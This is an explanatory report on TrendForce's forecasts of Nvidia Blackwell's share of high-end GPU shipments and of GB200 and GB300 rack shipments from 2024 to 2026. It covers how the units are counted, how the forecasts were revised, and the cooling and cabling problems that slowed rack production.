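# TrendForce's forecasts of Nvidia Blackwell's share and of GB200 and GB300 rack shipments

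## What does TrendForce forecast, and what do its numbers count?

TrendForce is a market-research firm in Taipei that forecasts shipments of chips, memory and servers. Since 2024 it has published several forecasts about Blackwell, the generation of AI chips that the American company Nvidia brought into volume production in 2025. Nvidia calls these chips GPUs (graphics processing units), though buyers use them mainly to train and run AI models. In a press release of 24 July 2025, *Blackwell to Account for Over 80% of NVIDIA’s High-End GPU Shipments* (2025), TrendForce projected that Blackwell would make up more than 80% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments that year. Seven months earlier, in *GB200 Rack Supply Chain Requires Further Optimization* (2024), it had postponed the expected peak in shipments of the GB200 rack, a cabinet-sized computer built around Blackwell GPUs, to between the second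 and third quarters of 2025.

The 80% figure is a share of GPUs. Nvidia could in principle reach it without shipping a single rack, because it also sells Blackwell GPUs for ordinary servers. The rack forecast covers the timing of shipments but gives no number of racks. For example, if manufacturers ship 1,000, 4,000, 4,000 and 1,000 racks in the four quarters of a year, or 1,000, 1,000, 4,000 and 4,000, the total is 10,000 either way, but the peak comes later in the second case. Chips and racks can also run on different schedules. In December 2024, according to TrendForce, production of Blackwell chips was going largely as expected, while suppliers of other parts of the server system were still making adjustments.

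### How TrendForce gathers and sells its figures

TrendForce began in 2000 as DRAMeXchange, a memory-chip research website where it still publishes releases. It now has more than 200 staff and also covers display panels, LEDs, solar power and AI servers. TrendForce's *About Us* describes its method in general terms. Analysts collect first-hand data from equipment brands, major suppliers and original design manufacturers (ODMs), companies such as Foxconn and Quanta that build servers for others. They combine this with secondary sources in models that focus on production capacity and manufacturing technology.

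Analysts with such contacts can hear about orders and production trouble well before any company reports its results, but they also repeat their contacts' mistakes. A manufacturer knows what it has been asked to build but much less about whether the customer's data center will have power and cooling ready. The press releases on Blackwell give no sample size or margin of error, so a reader cannot tell whether "over 80%" means 81% or 88%.

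TrendForce publishes some of its findings for free and sells the rest, and the paid report often comes first. *NVIDIA’s Blackwell GPU Will Become Mainstream in High-end GPU Market* (2024), whose full title includes a forecast share of 83%, went on sale on 23 July 2024, and a free release with the same figure followed a week later. That December, paying customers received *NVIDIA GB200 Racks May Delay in Shipment* (2024) eleven days before the public release on the delay. The sales page for the July report lists TrendForce's AI server package at $45,000.

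TrendForce offers a sample of its report *NVIDIA Plans to Launch GB300 in 2Q25*, dated 11 March 2025, with most of the text and the key figures removed. A heading gives the year's target for rack shipments as "Approximately XXXXK Racks", and a sentence gives Blackwell's share of high-end GPU platforms as "XXXX%". The title of a chart shows that TrendForce tracked quarterly shipments of GB200 and GB300 chips separately from shipments of complete systems, but the chart's data are missing. TrendForce sells the full seven-page report for 2,000, presumably US dollars.

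The public can therefore check TrendForce's forecasts of the 80% share and of the quarter in which rack shipments peak. Checking whether TrendForce lowered its annual rack total when it moved the forecast peak is much harder, because the March 2025 total is one of the masked figures. The sample also includes a disclaimer in which TrendForce does not guarantee the accuracy or completeness of its data and describes the contents as its judgment on the date of publication.

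### Chip generations and the machines they go into

Four product names recur in the forecasts. Hopper is the generation before Blackwell and includes the H100, the H200 and the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export controls. Blackwell's main chip is the B200. Blackwell Ultra, a mid-generation upgrade, is sold as the B300, and TrendForce includes it in Blackwell's share. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. According to *Methodology*, the research organisation Epoch AI's account of how it estimates AI chip sales, Nvidia first shipped the H100 in late 2022, the B200 in late 2024 and the B300 in mid-2025. Customers could therefore buy Hopper, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips in 2025, so TrendForce had to estimate the mix.

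A "G" in front of the chip's name marks a different product, which combines GPUs with Nvidia's Grace CPU (the general-purpose processor that feeds work to the GPUs). The GB200 has two Blackwell GPUs and one Grace, and the GB300 has two Blackwell Ultra GPUs and one Grace. Nvidia calls each of these modules a superchip.

Customers can buy Blackwell in two main forms. HGX is a design for a server with eight GPUs, usually paired with x86 CPUs from other companies. Data centers already ran Hopper GPUs in HGX servers, so switching to Blackwell required little change. The other form is a whole rack designed by Nvidia. TrendForce's *Blackwell Shipments Imminent, Total CoWoS Capacity Expected to Surge by Over 70%* described this in May 2024 as a break from Nvidia's earlier practice, because Nvidia supplies the CPUs and networking as well as the GPUs. The rack comes in two sizes, the NVL36 with 36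 GPUs and the NVL72 with 72.

In an NVL72, all 72 GPUs communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection, at a combined 130 terabytes per second. Nvidia says the rack "acts as a single, massive GPU", because software can spread one very large model across all 72 chips with little delay between them. HGX servers of the Hopper generation linked only eight GPUs this closely. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the rack's parts. It has 18 compute trays with two boards each, and each board holds one Grace CPU and two GPUs, for a total of 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs. Nine more trays hold the switches that route traffic between GPUs, and 5,184 copper cables connect the trays.

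The NVL72 produces more heat than fans can remove, so it needs liquid cooling, with coolant running through metal plates on the chips. Patel and colleagues put its power draw at about 120 kilowatts, and TrendForce puts it at about 140, while an air-cooled rack of H100s typically gets about 40. The GB300 version has the same 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as the GB200 version, so rack counts convert to GPU counts in the same way for both. NVIDIA gives each GPU in the GB300 version one and a half times the memory.

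### Dies, GPUs, modules and racks

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the finished component that goes on a circuit board, and "GPU" has traditionally meant one package. A Hopper package has one main processor die, while a Blackwell package has two, which software treats as one GPU.

Nvidia has sometimes counted its GPUs by package and sometimes by die. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the 1.3 million Hopper GPUs that the four largest cloud providers bought in 2024 with the 1.8 million Blackwell packages they had already bought in 2025. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reported that these packages contained 3.6 million dies. This meant that purchases had grown by 38% in packages but had nearly tripled in dies. At the same event Nvidia announced that it would count dies from Rubin onwards. Patel, Xie and Nishball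 (2025) pointed out in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that the Rubin rack would therefore be called NVL144, although it had 72 packages, like its predecessor. Nvidia later dropped the idea, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that the rack went back to the name NVL72. Nvidia's statements from the months in between may count dies. For example, Epoch AI read Huang's late-2025 figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs as 6 million dies, or 3 million packages.

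Counting dies instead of packages would change Blackwell's share as well as the total. Suppose Nvidia ships 80 Blackwell packages with two dies each and 20 Hopper packages with one die each. Blackwell's share is 80% by package but 89% by die (160 of 180).

TrendForce appears to count each Blackwell package as one GPU. *NVIDIA Blackwell's High Power Consumption Drives Cooling Demands* (2024) forecasts 60,000 NVL36 racks with 2.1 to 2.2 million Blackwell GPUs, and 60,000 times 36 is 2.16 million. The trade uses the name GB200 loosely. One heading in the same release gives "60,000 units" of GB200, and only the text below it makes clear that the units are racks. A reader who took them for GB200 modules, which have two GPUs each, would calculate 120,000 GPUs, too few by a factor of 18.

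The conversions for 10,000 machines of each kind are as follows.

| 10,000 of | CPU-GPU modules | GPUs (packages) | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 racks | 360,000 | 720,000 | 1,440,000 |
| NVL36 racks | 180,000 | 360,000 | 720,000 |
| HGX Blackwell servers | none | 80,000 | 160,000 |

If a rack forecast doesn't give the rack size, the GPU count inferred from it can be off by a factor of two. In May 2024 TrendForce expected Microsoft, Meta and Amazon's cloud business together to take more than 30,000 GB200 racks by 2025, without saying which size. 30,000 racks hold 1.08 million GPUs if all are NVL36 and 2.16 million if all are NVL72. A hybrid, the NVL36x2, uses cables to join two neighboring NVL36 racks into one system of 72 GPUs, which one analyst may count as two racks and another as one system. Patel and colleagues expected most customers to choose the hybrid, and in 2024 the problem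 looked serious. It mattered less once the NVL72 had become, in Epoch AI's judgment, by far the most popular form of Blackwell.

### A share of what?

"High-end GPU" is TrendForce's own category. TrendForce's *Semiconductor Membership Plans*, a catalogue of its paid data, divides AI chips into "High End (AI Training)" and "Mid-Low End (AI Inference)", where inference means running a finished model. These labels are a rough guide at best, since Nvidia markets the NVL72 heavily for inference. A later release, *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026), forecast that Blackwell would make up 71% of Nvidia's high-end shipments in 2026, Rubin 22% and Hopper 7%. These shares add up to 100%, so the high-end total includes only those three. TrendForce puts Nvidia's RTX PRO cards in the mid- to low-end group, which it expected to exceed 32% of total shipments. On those numbers,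 Blackwell's 71% of the high end would be about 48% of the total.

Other TrendForce percentages have different denominators. In September 2024, TrendForce said that Blackwell could exceed 80% of "the high-end GPU market". Taken literally, that market includes chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, so this would be a stronger claim than 80% of Nvidia's own shipments, but TrendForce probably worded it loosely. A month later, TrendForce's *Impending Launch of NVIDIA’s Blackwell and B300 Series Will Drive Shipments* (2024) put the GB racks at 41% of Nvidia's AI server shipments. This is consistent with a Blackwell share above 80%, because Blackwell GPUs also go into HGX servers.

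In July 2024 TrendForce expected HGX servers, GB200 racks and MGX machines (another Nvidia server design) to ship in the ratio 5:4:1, but it did not specify whether the ratio counted machines or GPUs. The racks would account for 40% of the GPUs if the ratio counted GPUs, but for most of them if it counted machines, because four NVL36 racks hold 144 GPUs and five HGX servers hold 40.

Blackwell's share of revenue also differs from its share of units, because a count of units gives an inexpensive H20 the same weight as a B300. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates average prices of about $11,400 for an H20 and $25,600 for an H100 or H200, and a range of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU for the GB200. If Blackwell GPUs average $37,500, the midpoint of that range, and make up exactly 80% of units, they bring in 85% of revenue when all the other GPUs are H200s and 93% when they are all H20s. Nvidia discloses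 much more about revenue than about units, so anyone who tests TrendForce's forecast against the company's accounts has to make this conversion, and the result depends on how many of the GPUs were H20s.

The price of a rack also includes more than Nvidia's revenue from GPUs. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of $3.2 million to $3.5 million for a GB200 NVL72. Part of that pays for NVLink equipment, which Nvidia reports under networking, and part goes to the companies that make the remaining components and assemble the rack.

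### When does a rack count?

Analysts can count a rack when an ODM finishes it, when a carrier delivers it, when a company books the sale, or when the customer switches it on. In a year of steep growth, these totals will differ.

Nvidia can record revenue for GPUs it has sold to an ODM while the rack they are meant for is still waiting for other parts. The ODM records its own sale later, when the finished rack ships. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, includes ODMs among its direct customers. The general rule, stated under *Revenue Recognition* in an older filing, is that delivery occurs on shipment, provided that title and the risk of loss have passed to the customer. During a hold-up in rack assembly, Nvidia's Blackwell revenue could therefore keep rising for a while as unfinished racks accumulated at the manufacturers.

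TrendForce's free releases don't define when a product counts as shipped. Since the firm surveys ODMs, its rack figures most likely count complete racks leaving the factory, and its figures for Blackwell's share of high-end GPUs most likely count chips leaving Nvidia. The same GPU could then appear in the chip figures for one quarter and in the rack figures for the next.

The wait between a working rack and a useful product can be even longer. Lockwood (2026) notes in *GTC 2026 recap* that Microsoft had its first GB200 NVL72 running in October 2024. OpenAI released the first model trained partly on such racks, GPT-5.2, in December 2025, and the first trained entirely on them, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. Some of those fourteen to sixteen months must have been spent waiting for enough racks to train a large model, so the gap overstates the delay for a typical rack that arrived in mid-2025.

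## How did TrendForce's forecasts change between 2024 and 2026?

From July 2024 to July 2025, TrendForce kept its forecast of Blackwell's 2025 share roughly the same. It pushed back its forecast of when the racks would ship, openly in December 2024 and more quietly during 2025. In April 2026, it sharply changed its forecast of Blackwell's 2026 share. The table dates each forecast by its public release, except the 28 August 2025 entry, which comes from the public summary of a paid report.

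| Date | Subject | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2024 | Share, 2025 | GB200 alone: nearly 40 to 50% of Nvidia's high-end GPUs |
| 30 May 2024 | Racks | More than 30,000 GB200 racks for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together by 2025, with the NVL36 first |
| 30 July 2024 | Share, 2025 | All Blackwell: nearly 83% |
| 30 July 2024 | Racks, 2025 | 60,000 GB200 NVL36 racks |
| 7 August 2024 | Share, 2025 | All Blackwell: over 80% |
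| 23 September 2024 | Share, 2025 | All Blackwell: "could exceed 80%" |
| 17 December 2024 | Racks, 2025 | GB200 peak moves to between the second and third quarters; NVL72 up to 80% of deployments |
| 6 January 2025 | Racks, 2025 | No noticeable climb before the second quarter |
| 12 February 2025 | Racks, 2025 | Possible slip of large-scale deployment to the second half |
| 24 July 2025 | Share, 2025 | All Blackwell: over 80% |
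| 28 August 2025 | Racks, 2025 | Slow early months, major output later |
| 18 March 2026 | Racks, 2026 | GB300: nearly 80% of shipments |
| 8 April 2026 | Share, 2026 | Blackwell 71%, Rubin 22%, Hopper 7% |
| 28 August 2026 | Racks, 2026 and 2027 | GB300 leads in 2026, Rubin racks in 2027 |

### Blackwell's share in 2025

The GB200's predecessor, the GH200, paired a Hopper GPU with a Grace CPU and made up only about 5% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments. Suppliers had much higher expectations for the GB200, and Kung (2024), in *Demand for NVIDIA’s Blackwell Platform Expected to Boost TSMC’s CoWoS Total Capacity*, gave projections that it could make up nearly 40 to 50% of those shipments in 2025.

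In July TrendForce forecast a share of nearly 83% for all Blackwell products, including the GPUs in HGX servers. The April forecast covered only the GB200, so the change from 50% to 83% is not an upgrade. The two forecasts could both be right. If the GB200 made up 45% of shipments, other Blackwell products 38% and Hopper 17%, the GB200 would be within the April range and Blackwell's total share would be 83%.

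TrendForce's expectations for the GB200 itself seem to have changed little that year. If July's 5:4:1 ratio counts GPUs, the GB200's forecast share was 40%, close to October's 41% for the GB racks. The comparison is rough because the two shares have slightly different denominators.

The later change from "nearly 83%" to "over 80%" wasn't a downgrade either, since TrendForce used both phrases in the July release. It repeated "over 80%" on 7 August in *NVIDIA's New B200A Targets OEM Customers* (2024) and added that Nvidia's total high-end shipments would grow by 55% in 2025. The same growth rate is in the title of a paid report from two days earlier, TrendForce's *Demand for NVIDIA's Product Lines for High-end GPUs Will Remain Strong* (2024). TrendForce was a little more cautious in September, writing in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform and ASIC Chip Upgrades to Boost Liquid Cooling Penetration*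 (2024) that Blackwell's share "could exceed" 80% and that the first shipments would be small because suppliers were still testing.

TrendForce's forecasts implied that Hopper shipments would fall by about two-thirds in 2025. In May it had expected Blackwell to stay below 10% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2024, which meant at least 90 of every 100 would be Hopper. With growth of 55%, those 100 GPUs would become 155 in 2025, and a Blackwell share above 80% would leave fewer than 31 for Hopper.

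TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB300 To Feature Enhanced Specifications* (2025) describes Hopper servers as still Nvidia's main source of shipments in March 2025, with Blackwell ramping up gradually since the start of the year. Demand for the H20 had also surged in China after the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Every additional H20 shipped raises the high-end total and so lowers Blackwell's share.

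TrendForce nevertheless repeated "over 80%" on 24 July 2025. A slow start makes that annual average harder to reach. For example, if a fifth of the year's GPUs shipped in the first quarter and 40% of those were Blackwell, Blackwell would have to average 90% over the rest of the year to reach 80%.

Lower sales of the H20, a Hopper chip, could raise Blackwell's share even if Blackwell shipments don't grow. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Near 88% in FY2Q26 Data Center Revenue* (2025) described H20 exports to China as uncertain in late August. Suppose Nvidia plans to ship 80 Blackwell and 30 Hopper GPUs, which gives Blackwell 73%. If it then loses the sale of 12 H20s, Blackwell's share rises to 82% with the same 80 GPUs. TrendForce gave no unit forecast with the July 2025 share, so the number of Blackwell GPUs, Hopper GPUs, or both may have changed while the percentage held steady.

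### The rack forecasts

TrendForce's two rack forecasts from 2024, 30,000 in May and 60,000 in July, aren't directly comparable because they count different things. The May figure covers three customers and racks of unspecified size, while the July figure is for the NVL36 and seems to cover all buyers. TrendForce expected Nvidia to launch the NVL36 at the end of 2024 and the NVL72 in 2025, because the NVL36 was simpler to build.

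Even these early forecasts came with warnings. In April Kung did not expect significant volumes of the GB200 before the fourth quarter of 2024 or the first quarter of 2025. In July TrendForce noted that liquid-cooled racks suited new data centers better than existing ones, and that some cloud companies might choose HGX servers to avoid depending on a single supplier's specifications. In August it expected liquid cooling to cause delays in 2025.

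TrendForce formally revised its forecast in a public release on December 17, 2024. It moved its forecast for peak GB200 rack shipments to between the second and third quarters of 2025 and said that shipments at the end of 2024 would fall short of the industry's expectations. It attributed the delay to the supply chain, which needed more time to adapt to the rack's high-speed connections and heat output.

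The length of the delay is hard to tell because TrendForce's releases of April, May, July, August and September had not named a peak quarter. The best clue is the title of its paid report of 6 December, where TrendForce gave the fourth quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 as the original dates for the delayed shipments. Moving them to the second or third quarter of 2025 means a delay of one to three quarters.

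In the same release, TrendForce changed its forecast of rack sizes and now expected the NVL72 to account for up to 80% of deployments in 2025. This change could cut the forecast number of racks almost in half without lowering the number of GPUs. If 80% of racks are NVL72s and the rest are NVL36s, the average rack holds 64.8 GPUs, so about 33,000 racks would hold the 2.16 million GPUs in July's forecast of 60,000 NVL36s.

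It is not public whether TrendForce changed its forecast of total shipments for 2025. The December release and the public releases of January, February, March and July 2025 contain no annual total. The only known target dates from March 2025, and TrendForce masked the number in its sample. TrendForce's public revision for 2025 was therefore to the timing of shipments. A later peak can reduce the annual total if manufacturers can't make up the lost months by December, but TrendForce did not publish that conclusion.

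The expected timing of rack shipments continued to slip after December, although TrendForce's *AI Server Market Will Keep Growing Through 2025* (2025), published on 6 January, still fits the December forecast. TrendForce expected no noticeable climb in shipments until the second quarter, partly because the first quarter has fewer working days.

In February, TrendForce's *AI Server Growth in 2025 Faces Uncertainties* (2025) set out three scenarios for AI server shipments from all makers. Shipments would grow by nearly 28% for the year in the most probable scenario and by nearly 35% in the most optimistic. In the worst case, which TrendForce considered the second most probable, growth would slow to between 20 and 25%. TrendForce gave three causes for that case: stricter US export rules, weaker demand for expensive AI systems after DeepSeek, and the racks' complex design, which would push large-scale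 deployment into the second half of 2025.

By May TrendForce expected GB200 rack shipments to increase after the second quarter. In July it reported that they had been rising gradually since the second quarter began. In its August summary, TrendForce wrote that complex assembly had slowed shipments in the early months and that major output was still to come. According to the report's table of contents, the higher volume would come in the second half.

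TrendForce's August description of rack timing resembles February's worst case. The August report covers the GB200 and GB300 together, so it does not strictly contradict the December forecast, which covered only the GB200. The GB200 could have peaked in the third quarter while the GB300 added volume in the fourth. But TrendForce still called the GB200 the main model in August, and if major output was yet to come, the peak could no longer have been as early as the second quarter. TrendForce did not announce this as a second postponement.

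### The cut from 50,000–80,000 racks

The best-known cut to a GB200 forecast came from analysts outside TrendForce. In January 2025 the Taiwanese technology newspaper DigiTimes quoted unnamed industry analysts who had lowered their 2025 forecast from 50,000–80,000 NVL72 racks to 25,000–35,000, a 54% drop between midpoints. The story spread through English-language coverage such as Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*.

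DigiTimes's revision appeared about a month after TrendForce's postponement and concerned the same product, so readers can easily confuse the two. DigiTimes's analysts changed their forecast of the number of racks. Like TrendForce, they expected high-volume shipments to start in the second quarter.

The analysts' reason for the cut is not known. Tom's Hardware suggested that buyers might prefer x86 processors to Nvidia's Arm-based Grace, might lack the power and cooling for such dense racks, or might be waiting for the GB300. These are all guesses about demand, whereas TrendForce's explanation in December was about supply. Foxconn and Quanta, two of the main manufacturers, said their GB200 schedules were on track. The cut did not cover Blackwell GPUs in x86 servers, so if customers bought HGX machines instead of racks, Blackwell's share of Nvidia's shipments would not fall.

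The analysts' lowered forecast of 25,000 to 35,000 NVL72 racks amounts to 1.8 to 2.52 million GPUs, close to the 2.1 to 2.2 million that TrendForce had forecast half a year earlier, in July 2024. Their original range amounts to 3.6 to 5.76 million. The heading above TrendForce's figure of 60,000 racks suggests that it covers the whole GB200 line. If so, TrendForce had been much more cautious than these analysts from the start, and their cut brought them down to its level. If TrendForce instead expected NVL72 racks on top of the 60,000 NVL36 racks, its total was higher and the agreement is partly a coincidence.

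### The forecast for 2026

By early 2026, the GB300 had become Nvidia's main rack. In March, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026) put the first Rubin chip shipments around the third quarter of 2026, with racks ramping up towards the end of that quarter. TrendForce expected the GB300 to reach nearly 80% of shipments that year. This is most likely a share of rack shipments, since the figure appears in a passage about Nvidia's racks. It is separate from the forecast that Blackwell would make up 80% of GPUs in 2025.

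Three weeks later, on 8 April, TrendForce revised the mix of GPU generations.

| Share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026 | Earlier forecast | Forecast of 8 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 61% | 71% |
| Rubin | 29% | 22% |
| Hopper | 10% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

Both columns are forecasts for 2026, although TrendForce's statement that it expected Blackwell "to grow markedly from 61% to 71%" sounds like growth from one year to the next. The column with the 61% gives Rubin 29%, and Rubin chips were not due to ship until the third quarter of 2026, so it cannot describe 2025. Neither column shows Blackwell's actual share in 2025, so the 61% is not evidence that the forecast of over 80% for that year was far too high.

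TrendForce lowered its Rubin forecast because Rubin was running late. Its new memory, HBM4, needed validation, its network hardware was changing to a new generation, and its higher power consumption required more advanced liquid cooling. TrendForce lowered its Hopper forecast because H200 deliveries depended on relations between the United States and China. It expected the GB300 and B300 to make up most of Blackwell's shipments, though existing orders and cost-conscious buyers might keep the GB200 and B200 shipping through the second half of the year.

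TrendForce barely changed its forecast of growth in high-end shipments in 2026, lowering it from 26.8% to around 26%. If 2025 shipments are set at 100, its forecast for 2026 fell from about 37 to 28 for Rubin GPUs and from about 13 to 9 for Hopper, but rose from 77 to 89 for Blackwell. TrendForce was assuming that Nvidia would make up for nearly all of the reduction in Rubin and Hopper shipments with Blackwell GPUs.

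If Blackwell did make up 80 of the 100 GPUs in 2025, the old forecast implied that its shipments would fall slightly in 2026, while the new one implies that they will grow by about 12%.

Suppliers sounded more confident that summer. *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reports that makers of Nvidia servers expected to finish the product transition in the second quarter and see an upswing from the third. This is compatible with TrendForce's April forecast, which still put Rubin at more than a fifth of the year's GPUs.

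TrendForce covered the subject again in late August but published no new shares for the three generations, so 71%, 22% and 7% remain its latest public figures for 2026. In *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026), TrendForce expected GB300 racks to lead shipments in 2026, with strong demand through the first half of 2027, and the Rubin rack to take the largest portion in 2027. The contents page of *NVIDIA Data Center Boom Fuels GB/VR Rack Demand* (2026), a paid TrendForce report published the day before, adds that orders from neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computing) would significantly boost rack shipments in 2026.

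TrendForce again left the number of racks out of its free release, but it published their value, which allows a crude estimate. It forecast that NVL72 racks would be worth more than $710 billion in 2027, an increase of 214%, which implies about $226 billion in 2026. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $3.2 million to $3.5 million per GB200 rack, that would buy 65,000 to 71,000 racks. TrendForce's own number is probably lower, because GB300 racks may cost more than GB200 racks and TrendForce expected Rubin racks to cost about twice as much as GB300 racks.

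TrendForce's 22% forecast for Rubin now looks high. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reports that Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for hyperscale computing, announced on 1 December 2026 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks, or 72,000 GPUs, a month. Six months at that rate would yield 432,000 GPUs. That would be 22% of the year's high-end shipments only if Nvidia shipped no more than 2 million in total, and its four largest cloud customers alone had already bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages by March 2025. Rubin could still come close to 22% if the monthly rate is far above 1,000 racks or if Nvidia has shipped many Rubin chips that are not yet in finished racks.

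## Why were GB200 racks hard to build, and how did the GB300 replace them?

A manufacturer has to get 72 GPUs working together, with liquid cooling and thousands of cables, before it can ship a GB200 NVL72 rack, whereas an HGX server has only eight GPUs on one board. In December 2024, TrendForce named cooling and connections as the two difficulties when it postponed its expected peak.

The Financial Times gave a fuller account on 27 May 2025, by which time suppliers including Foxconn, Inventec, Dell and Wistron had reportedly overcome the worst problems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, unnamed engineers told the newspaper about overheating, leaking coolant, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. Reuters reported briefly on the article in *Nvidia's suppliers resolve AI 'rack' issues in boost to sales*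 but said it had not verified it.

Nvidia has confirmed that the racks were hard to build, but not these particular faults. In NVIDIA's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held a day after the article appeared, chief financial officer Colette Kress called the racks "complex to build". She said manufacturing yields, the share of units that pass their tests, had improved significantly. This implies that yields were a problem earlier, but she gave no figure.

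### Cooling

TrendForce puts an NVL72 rack at about 140 kilowatts, roughly double the 60 to 80 it gave for a typical 2024 rack of HGX servers. In March 2025 it gave a slightly lower figure for the GB200 version, 125 to 130. Most of the heat comes from the GPUs. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put each GPU in the GB200 at 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, so the rack's 72 GPUs produce about 86 kilowatts.

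A coolant distribution unit pumps liquid to the rack and regulates its flow. A manifold, a pipe with an outlet for each tray, divides the liquid among the trays. The liquid enters each tray through a quick disconnect, a coupling that closes when a technician removes the tray. It then flows through cold plates, which are metal plates on the chips. The warm liquid returns to the distribution unit, which passes the heat to the room's air or the building's water circuit.

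Few existing data centers had a suitable water circuit, so many operators had to start with the air option. This usually requires a "sidecar", a distribution unit in a cabinet next to the rack. According to TrendForce, a sidecar in December 2024 could remove 60 to 80 kilowatts, only about half of an NVL72's heat. Larger units that use the building's water could remove more than 1.3 megawatts, enough for nine racks, but TrendForce did not expect this method to spread rapidly until 2027 (*Liquid Cooling to Scale in AI Data Centers*, 2025).

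Meta modified the rack so that it could use its older buildings. In *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)*, Arnold and Bowman (2025) describe a version that divides the 72 GPUs between two racks and adds four cabinets of air-assisted cooling, so the system takes up six cabinets instead of one. It is larger partly because Meta also doubled the number of CPUs.

Leaks can start wherever two parts of the coolant circuit meet. The quick disconnects are especially vulnerable because they sit at the back of the tray, where a technician sliding it in cannot see whether they line up. NVIDIA designed a "floating" connection that shifts slightly to help them align. In August 2024, SemiAnalysis reported leaking quick disconnects, along with overheating and power delivery problems. Good quick disconnects were also scarce. In September 2024, TrendForce reported that most came from four Western companies and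 expected two Taiwanese suppliers, LOTES and Fositek, to relieve the shortage by mid-2025.

Arnold and Bowman's account of Meta's leak sensors shows where engineers expect leaks. If a sensor detects a small leak at a cold plate or coupling, the system reports it, and technicians can replace the tray without an interruption. If there is liquid at the bottom of a tray, the system puts the equipment on standby and stops the coolant. If the leak is at the manifold or in the rack's drip pan, the system also cuts the power, and Meta may have to return the whole rack.

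Nvidia's racks have similar safeguards. An example log in *Leak Detection*, a page of Nvidia's operating manual, lists four "large" leak alarms on two machines within five weeks. All four cleared within two minutes, so they may have been tests or false alarms. The manual shows that Nvidia plans for leaks, but not how often the first racks leaked.

The evidence on overheating is weaker. In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the rack design several times because the GPUs overheated. According to Data Center Dynamics, unnamed Nvidia employees said that the 36-GPU rack had similar trouble, so halving the number of GPUs did not solve the problem. Jensen Huang dismissed the reports that week. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that production was "in full steam" but notes that he did not specifically address overheating. The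 published summaries of the Financial Times article say that the suppliers made "a series of breakthroughs" but do not explain how they fixed the overheating or the leaks.

Nvidia's racks helped to make liquid cooling much more common, and TrendForce raised its forecasts several times.

| Date of TrendForce's release | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | | over 20% | | |
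| August 2025 | 14% | 33% | | |
| November 2025 | | | 47% | |
| August 2026 | | about 33% | 53% | almost 60% |

The rows measure different things. The August 2025 figures are for AI data centers, the 47% in TrendForce's *AI to Reshape the Global Technology Landscape in 2026* (2025) seems to be for server racks, and TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling Becomes Standard for High-End AI Infrastructure* (2026) counts AI chips. The 33% for 2025 is compatible with TrendForce's expectation that Blackwell would exceed 80% of Nvidia's high-end GPUs that year, because the 33% also covers other companies' chips and many Blackwell GPUs went into fan-cooled HGX servers.

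### The copper connections

The GPUs in an HGX server share a circuit board with the switch chips that connect them, so signals travel along lines printed on the board. In an NVL72, signals travel between trays through cables. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the layout for the GB300 version, which has the same number of trays and switches as the GB200. Each of the 72 GPUs has 18 NVLink ports, and each port connects to a different one of the rack's 18 switch chips, which makes 1,296 links. Each link needs four copper cables, for a total of 5,184.

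Four cartridges at the back of the rack hold these cables, and every tray has to plug into them. According to NVIDIA, the connections produce 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kilograms) of force between the rack's components and its frame, so the company added more than 100 pounds of steel. The connectors also have to prevent crosstalk, in which a signal in one pair of wires disturbs the next pair and the receiving chip misreads the data.

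Nvidia could have used optical cables instead. Patel and colleagues calculated that the rack would need 648 transceivers, devices that convert electrical signals to light and back. The transceivers would add about 19 kilowatts of heat, cost about $550,000 before Nvidia's markup, and fail more often than copper. But copper carries such fast signals only over short distances, so Nvidia had to put the GPUs very close together, which made cooling harder.

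With so many cables in each rack, even a low defect rate affects many racks. If one cable in 10,000 were bad and the defects were independent, about 40% of racks would have at least one bad cable.

A bad connection can delay many healthy GPUs because of how they divide the work. In tensor parallelism, each GPU calculates part of one layer of an AI model, and the group has to combine the parts before it can start the next layer. The whole group stops if one GPU stops, and if a GPU only loses a few of its links, the others may have to wait for it at every layer.

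Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia, estimated in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* how failed GPUs would affect a cluster of about 32,000. If 0.1% of the GPUs (32) fail, each in a different group of 64, then 2,048 GPUs stop working, or 6.4% of the cluster. With groups of eight, the same failures stop only 0.8%. The researchers modelled these failures and did not measure them on NVL72 racks. They also proposed software that lets a group continue with its remaining GPUs. In their simulations, it kept the loss of training speed to about 3%, even with many failures.

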